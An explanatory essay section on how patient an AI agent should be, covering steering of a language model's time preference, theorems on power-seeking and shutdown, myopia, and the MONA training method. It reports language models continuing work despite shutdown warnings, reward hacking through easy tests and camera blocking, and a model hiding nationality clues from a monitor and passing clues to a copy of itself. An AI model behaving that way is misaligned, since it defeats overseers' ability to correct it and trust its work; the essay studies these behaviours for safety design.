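If a model's patience depends on wording, a designer might try to change it directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices about time. In activation patching, one of their four methods, they ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. All four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. In these layers, the model's activity represented time horizons in order from seconds to centuries. A clear leaning towards one option appeared only at the markers between the user's message and the model's reply.

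They then added a fixed pattern of activity, called a steering vector, to the model as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise an even chance to 77%. In open-ended replies, the model talked more about strategy or more about urgent fixes, depending on the direction of steering. Stronger steering made the text worse. Steering worked poorly at layer 26, even though a simple classifier could identify the preference there with 99.2% accuracy, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect may not be the best one for changing it.

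These experiments are good evidence that particular layers influence one small model's choice. They don't show a designer how to set γ to 0.99, because the steering changes how often the model favours long-term answers, not the premium it requires for each year of delay. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights with further training, may be more precise. Buchanan and Foster used it to give an open model preset levels of risk aversion, and the model's choices matched the targets closely. A designer could try the same with a discount factor, but would have to check that the new preference carried over to other kinds of decision.

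### A checklist for a sound measurement

1. Describe outcomes in terms of welfare. For example, offer to prevent a day of equally severe pain for ten people now or for more people in five years, and state that no other treatment will become available. If the model is indifferent at twelve people, its discount rate for welfare is about 3.6% a year.
2. State that both outcomes are certain, and check that the model believes it.
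3. Specify whose decision it is. Ask separately about the model's own choice as an agent, its advice to a client and its prediction of what people would choose.
4. Use a wide enough range of offers, including some where waiting brings no gain. Report every question on which the model never switched and every model excluded from the fit.
5. Repeat each question in both orders and with different labels, wordings and languages. Look at the results for each order before averaging them.
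6. Test for consistency. A longer delay should never need a smaller premium, and a curve fitted to some delays should predict choices at others. Add the same wait to both options to look for reversals.
7. Compare the curve with behaviour in a task, such as the earlier test in which the model only has to decide whether to buy a better vending machine. Use the curve to predict that decision in advance. If the prediction fails, don't use the curve to forecast what the model will do as an agent.

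## Deciding how patient an agent should be

The planning horizon that scores highest under an agent's objective may not be the safest one. If the objective is slightly wrong, a patient agent has more reason than an impatient one to protect its ability to pursue that objective, even from people who want to correct it. But an impatient agent has less reason to avoid delayed harm. The ethical case against pure time preference concerns what the objective should be, not what happens if the designer gets it wrong, so it doesn't settle how patient the agent should be.

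### Patience and power

Money, working equipment and freedom of movement help with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this observation into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state s as

((1−γ)/γ) × the average of (V*(s) − R(s))

where V*(s) is the highest discounted value the agent can achieve from s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and the average covers many possible reward functions.

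Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. This holds for every γ, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

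Turner and colleagues' broader theorem covers agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger sets of states where they can remain, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In a toy example, the agent can stay in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. The theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the ways to reassign rewards among states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this bound to three-quarters. For γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

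A small case shows how γ can matter. An agent can shut down, or it can spend one step in a corridor and then settle in the best of several rooms. The off state, the corridor and each room have independent random rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Running on is better if

(1−γ) × corridor + γ × best room > off state

The off state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of this equals the average of the left-hand side. The best of the three rooms has an average reward of 3/4, so the chance is 1/2 + γ/4.

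| γ | Running on is better, 3 rooms | Running on is better, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

Impatience helps here only because the corridor delays the benefit of having more rooms. If the agent could enter any room directly, continuing to run would be better 75% or 99% of the time at every γ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly notes that agents with γ near 0 may gather whatever power benefits them quickly.

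The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite problems where the agent can see the state, but learned policies are rarely optimal. They also treat all reassignments of the rewards alike, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also say they don't yet know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect these results to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the states it met during training. They considered an agent that enters a new situation where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a reward function that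 favours avoiding shutdown, provided γ is high enough. When there are many such states, most of the equally likely reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Thorstad is right that training usually carries over to similar cases, so these theorems can't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. They do show that a designer shouldn't expect an agent to accept shutdown merely because its objective doesn't include survival.

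### What a patient agent would give up to keep running

An agent usually has to spend time or resources to interfere with its off switch. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that this deters an agent less the more patient it is. He assumes that a number can measure how well the agent does at each step, and that the agent cares only about these numbers and when shutdown happens. He also assumes that the agent can compare any two courses of events, and that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available.

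His example is an agent that tries to discover facts. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, as any agent with γ above about 0.495 would, and that it values finding nothing at step 2 the same as being off. It must then be willing to give up 50 facts at step 1 to stay on and find 101 at step 2. If it expected to find 101 facts at every later step, it would give up to 909 at γ = 0.9 and 9,999 at γ = 0.99 to stay on.

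The theorem also applies to an agent that expects running on to be worse than shutdown. Such an agent will make sacrifices to get itself switched off, and a more patient one will sacrifice more. The theorem describes how much an agent would be willing to sacrifice, not whether it can find a way to tamper with the switch. Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but warns that each reduction in patience also makes an agent less useful. The approach works only if tampering always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent would be willing to make.

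A related theorem of Thornley's shows that agents act on their preference between being on and being off. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down should change what an agent believes, because people seldom make an urgent request without a reason. An agent that then expects disaster if it continues may prefer to stop. The objection also applies to the theorem on patience, where a patient agent would do more than an impatient one to comply. But it assumes that the agent interprets the request correctly and cares about the disaster, which a designer worried about a faulty objective can't rely on.

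Experiments on shutdown provide little evidence about patience so far. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. These models may have been trying to finish their current task, which a very impatient agent might also do.

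A designer could instead make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to compare only runs of the same length. These agents chose almost at random between short and long runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose. Thorstad objects that this wastes good opportunities. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5. With ten possible lengths and a large reward only in the longest, it would miss about nine-tenths of the possible reward.

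### Restricting long-term planners

In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues argued that nobody should ever develop agents that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people, because ensuring the safety of such agents is especially hard. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) calls these "long-term planning agents".

The theorems on power and shutdown give some support to a ban on long-range planning by AI agents, but they don't prove that every other safeguard would fail. A ban would also lose the benefits of such planning, such as better vaccine programmes or flood defences. The case for a ban therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how well other safeguards work, neither of which can be settled by a theorem.

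It would also be hard to decide which agents the rule covers, because a language model's patience is hard to measure. A limit on the length of training tasks could miss an agent that plans a long project as a series of short ones. Some agents may also keep learning after release, turning plans they once worked out slowly into habits, so inspecting them once before release would not be enough. A rule based on what an agent can do without human approval would be easier to enforce, though it would also restrict some harmless agents.

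### What an impatient agent ignores

Lowering γ makes an agent less willing to resist threats to its future, but it also reduces the weight the agent gives to every delayed harm. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 10,000 units a thousand steps away counts as a loss of about 0.43 units now, so the agent will accept it in return for an immediate gain of half a unit.

The agent will also accept the same deal at every later step. At this discount factor, an endless series of half-unit gains has a discounted value of 50, while the losses total only 43. After a thousand steps, the agent gains half a unit and loses 10,000 at each step, and it still accepts every new deal. Its choices are time-consistent and correct by its own objective.

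The table compares this danger with the danger that an agent will resist shutdown to protect its future reward. The middle column shows the most that an agent expecting 1 unit of reward per step from the next step on would give up now to prevent a shutdown at that step.

| γ | Would give up to keep running | Weight of losing 10,000 in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | almost 0 |
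| 0.99 | 99 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 3,677 |
| 1 | unlimited | 10,000 |

No single discount factor makes the agent both indifferent to its own survival and careful about distant harm. A later penalty doesn't help, because the agent discounts that too. A designer can penalize the agent for the harm when it acts, but then someone has to foresee the harm and estimate its size.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

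A myopic agent is the extreme case, caring only about the present step or the present training episode (one attempt at a task). *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself considers only the short term. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition.

The essay tests whether an agent is myopic with a button that gives it 1 unit of reward in this episode but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, and a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims after release would make the same kind of trade. Pressing the button is therefore reassuring as evidence against deception, but it would be alarming if the 10 units represented harm to people.

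Selection between training runs can produce long-term behaviour. Suppose a developer rewards each episode separately, but after 50 episodes copies the systems with the highest totals. A system that always presses the button gets 1 unit in the first episode and −9 in each of the other 49, a total of −440. A system that never presses gets 0, so the developer copies it, even though pressing increases the reward within any given episode. David Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding an outer round of selection sometimes produced this kind of long-term behaviour.

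An agent trained on short episodes can also learn to pursue long-term results if its reward implicitly depends on them. For example, if a programmer rates each new feature by how many users it is expected to attract over the next year, a system can earn high ratings by forecasting user growth and choosing whatever increases it. Imitation may have a similar effect, since a model that copies a far-sighted businessperson may copy the planning too.

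The remaining routes are more speculative. A goal may be simpler to learn if it has no end date. A system with a faulty goal might also score better in training if it cared about what happened afterwards, because it would then behave well to avoid correction. Training might therefore strengthen its long-term concern.

Even an agent that cares only about its present reward may refrain from pressing the button if it doesn't know what time step it is in. Suppose pressing earns 1 unit but takes 10 units from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose more than it gains. *Open Problems with Myopia* also considers an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose. If both refrain it gets 0, and if both press it gets −9, so it might refrain. Ordinary training works against this reasoning,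 because pressing still earns 1 unit more than refraining in any given episode.

Of these routes, only the effect of selection has support beyond argument, and nobody knows how often they occur in large models. Developers should therefore test directly for long-term behaviour and count the selection of models between runs as part of training.

### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to combine short-sighted training with useful long-term behaviour. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training adjusts the agent to maximise

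immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests score 1 for being correct, whether they are thorough or very easy. The program then scores 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough tests, or 1 for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, which total 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA uses only the tests' own score when it adjusts the test-writing, and that score is 1 either way, so it doesn't favour easy tests.

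Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The theorem describes which behavior training rewards, so it doesn't rule out long-term aims that a model acquires in some other way. A MONA agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about the present step.

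The experiments used three tasks:

- In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code. Ordinary training led to easy tests and code that failed on better, held-out tests. MONA earned less of the reward used in training but did better on the held-out tests.
- In the second, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right answer in the data every time, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid clues to nationality in its tone, describing identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it made about as many correct decisions as possible without using nationality.
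- In the third, an agent in a grid world had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned this trick, and the MONA agent did not.

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding such mentions, but the model still hid the clues. The hiding therefore didn't depend on the penalty, and the researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

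The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided each loan, the agent learned to pass clues to the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval resembles the value estimate that a planner uses where its search stops. A designer would normally improve that estimate by training it on real outcomes, but training approval this way would bring back the incentive that the method is meant to remove.

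MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until they saw how the game developed. In the grid world, less accurate approval also made the agent worse at its task. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored its performance without tampering, but with a longer horizon it used the camera trick again.

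MONA does not prevent harm that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so the results are good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence about agents that work for weeks.

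### Choosing what to give up

A fixed end date is simpler than an overseer. An agent that earns 1 unit of reward per step and counts nothing after step 1,000 would give up almost 1,000 units at the start to prevent a shutdown, but at most 10 when ten steps remain. Because the date doesn't move, the agent also avoids postponing endlessly, as a planner with a constant horizon can. But it has no reason to prevent damage that appears after step 1,000.

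| Option | What it gives up | What can still go wrong | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | Late benefits, and care about late harm | The agent seizes power that pays off quickly | Thornley's theorem on patience, and arithmetic |
| Fixed end date | Everything after the date | The agent resists an early shutdown or leaves damage behind | Arithmetic and argument |
| Indifference to running time | Gains from running longer | The agent does harm during a run of any length | Small grid-world experiments |
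| Overseer's foresight | Good plans the overseer can't recognise | The agent misleads the overseer or does harm in one step | A theorem about incentives and three small experiments |
| Full patience with other safeguards | Protection if the safeguards fail | The agent has the most to gain from defeating them | Argument |

A designer can evaluate an agent's work by its long-term effects even if the agent doesn't plan for them. For a short, well-defined job, an agent with a fixed end date is reasonable if people check its work for delayed harm and score it with a high evaluation discount factor. For a long project whose steps people can judge, relying on an overseer's approval sacrifices less than a fixed end date does. Full patience is easiest to defend when the agent has few ways to affect its own off switch, as with a program that proposes a 50-year flood-defence plan but can't spend money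 or give orders.
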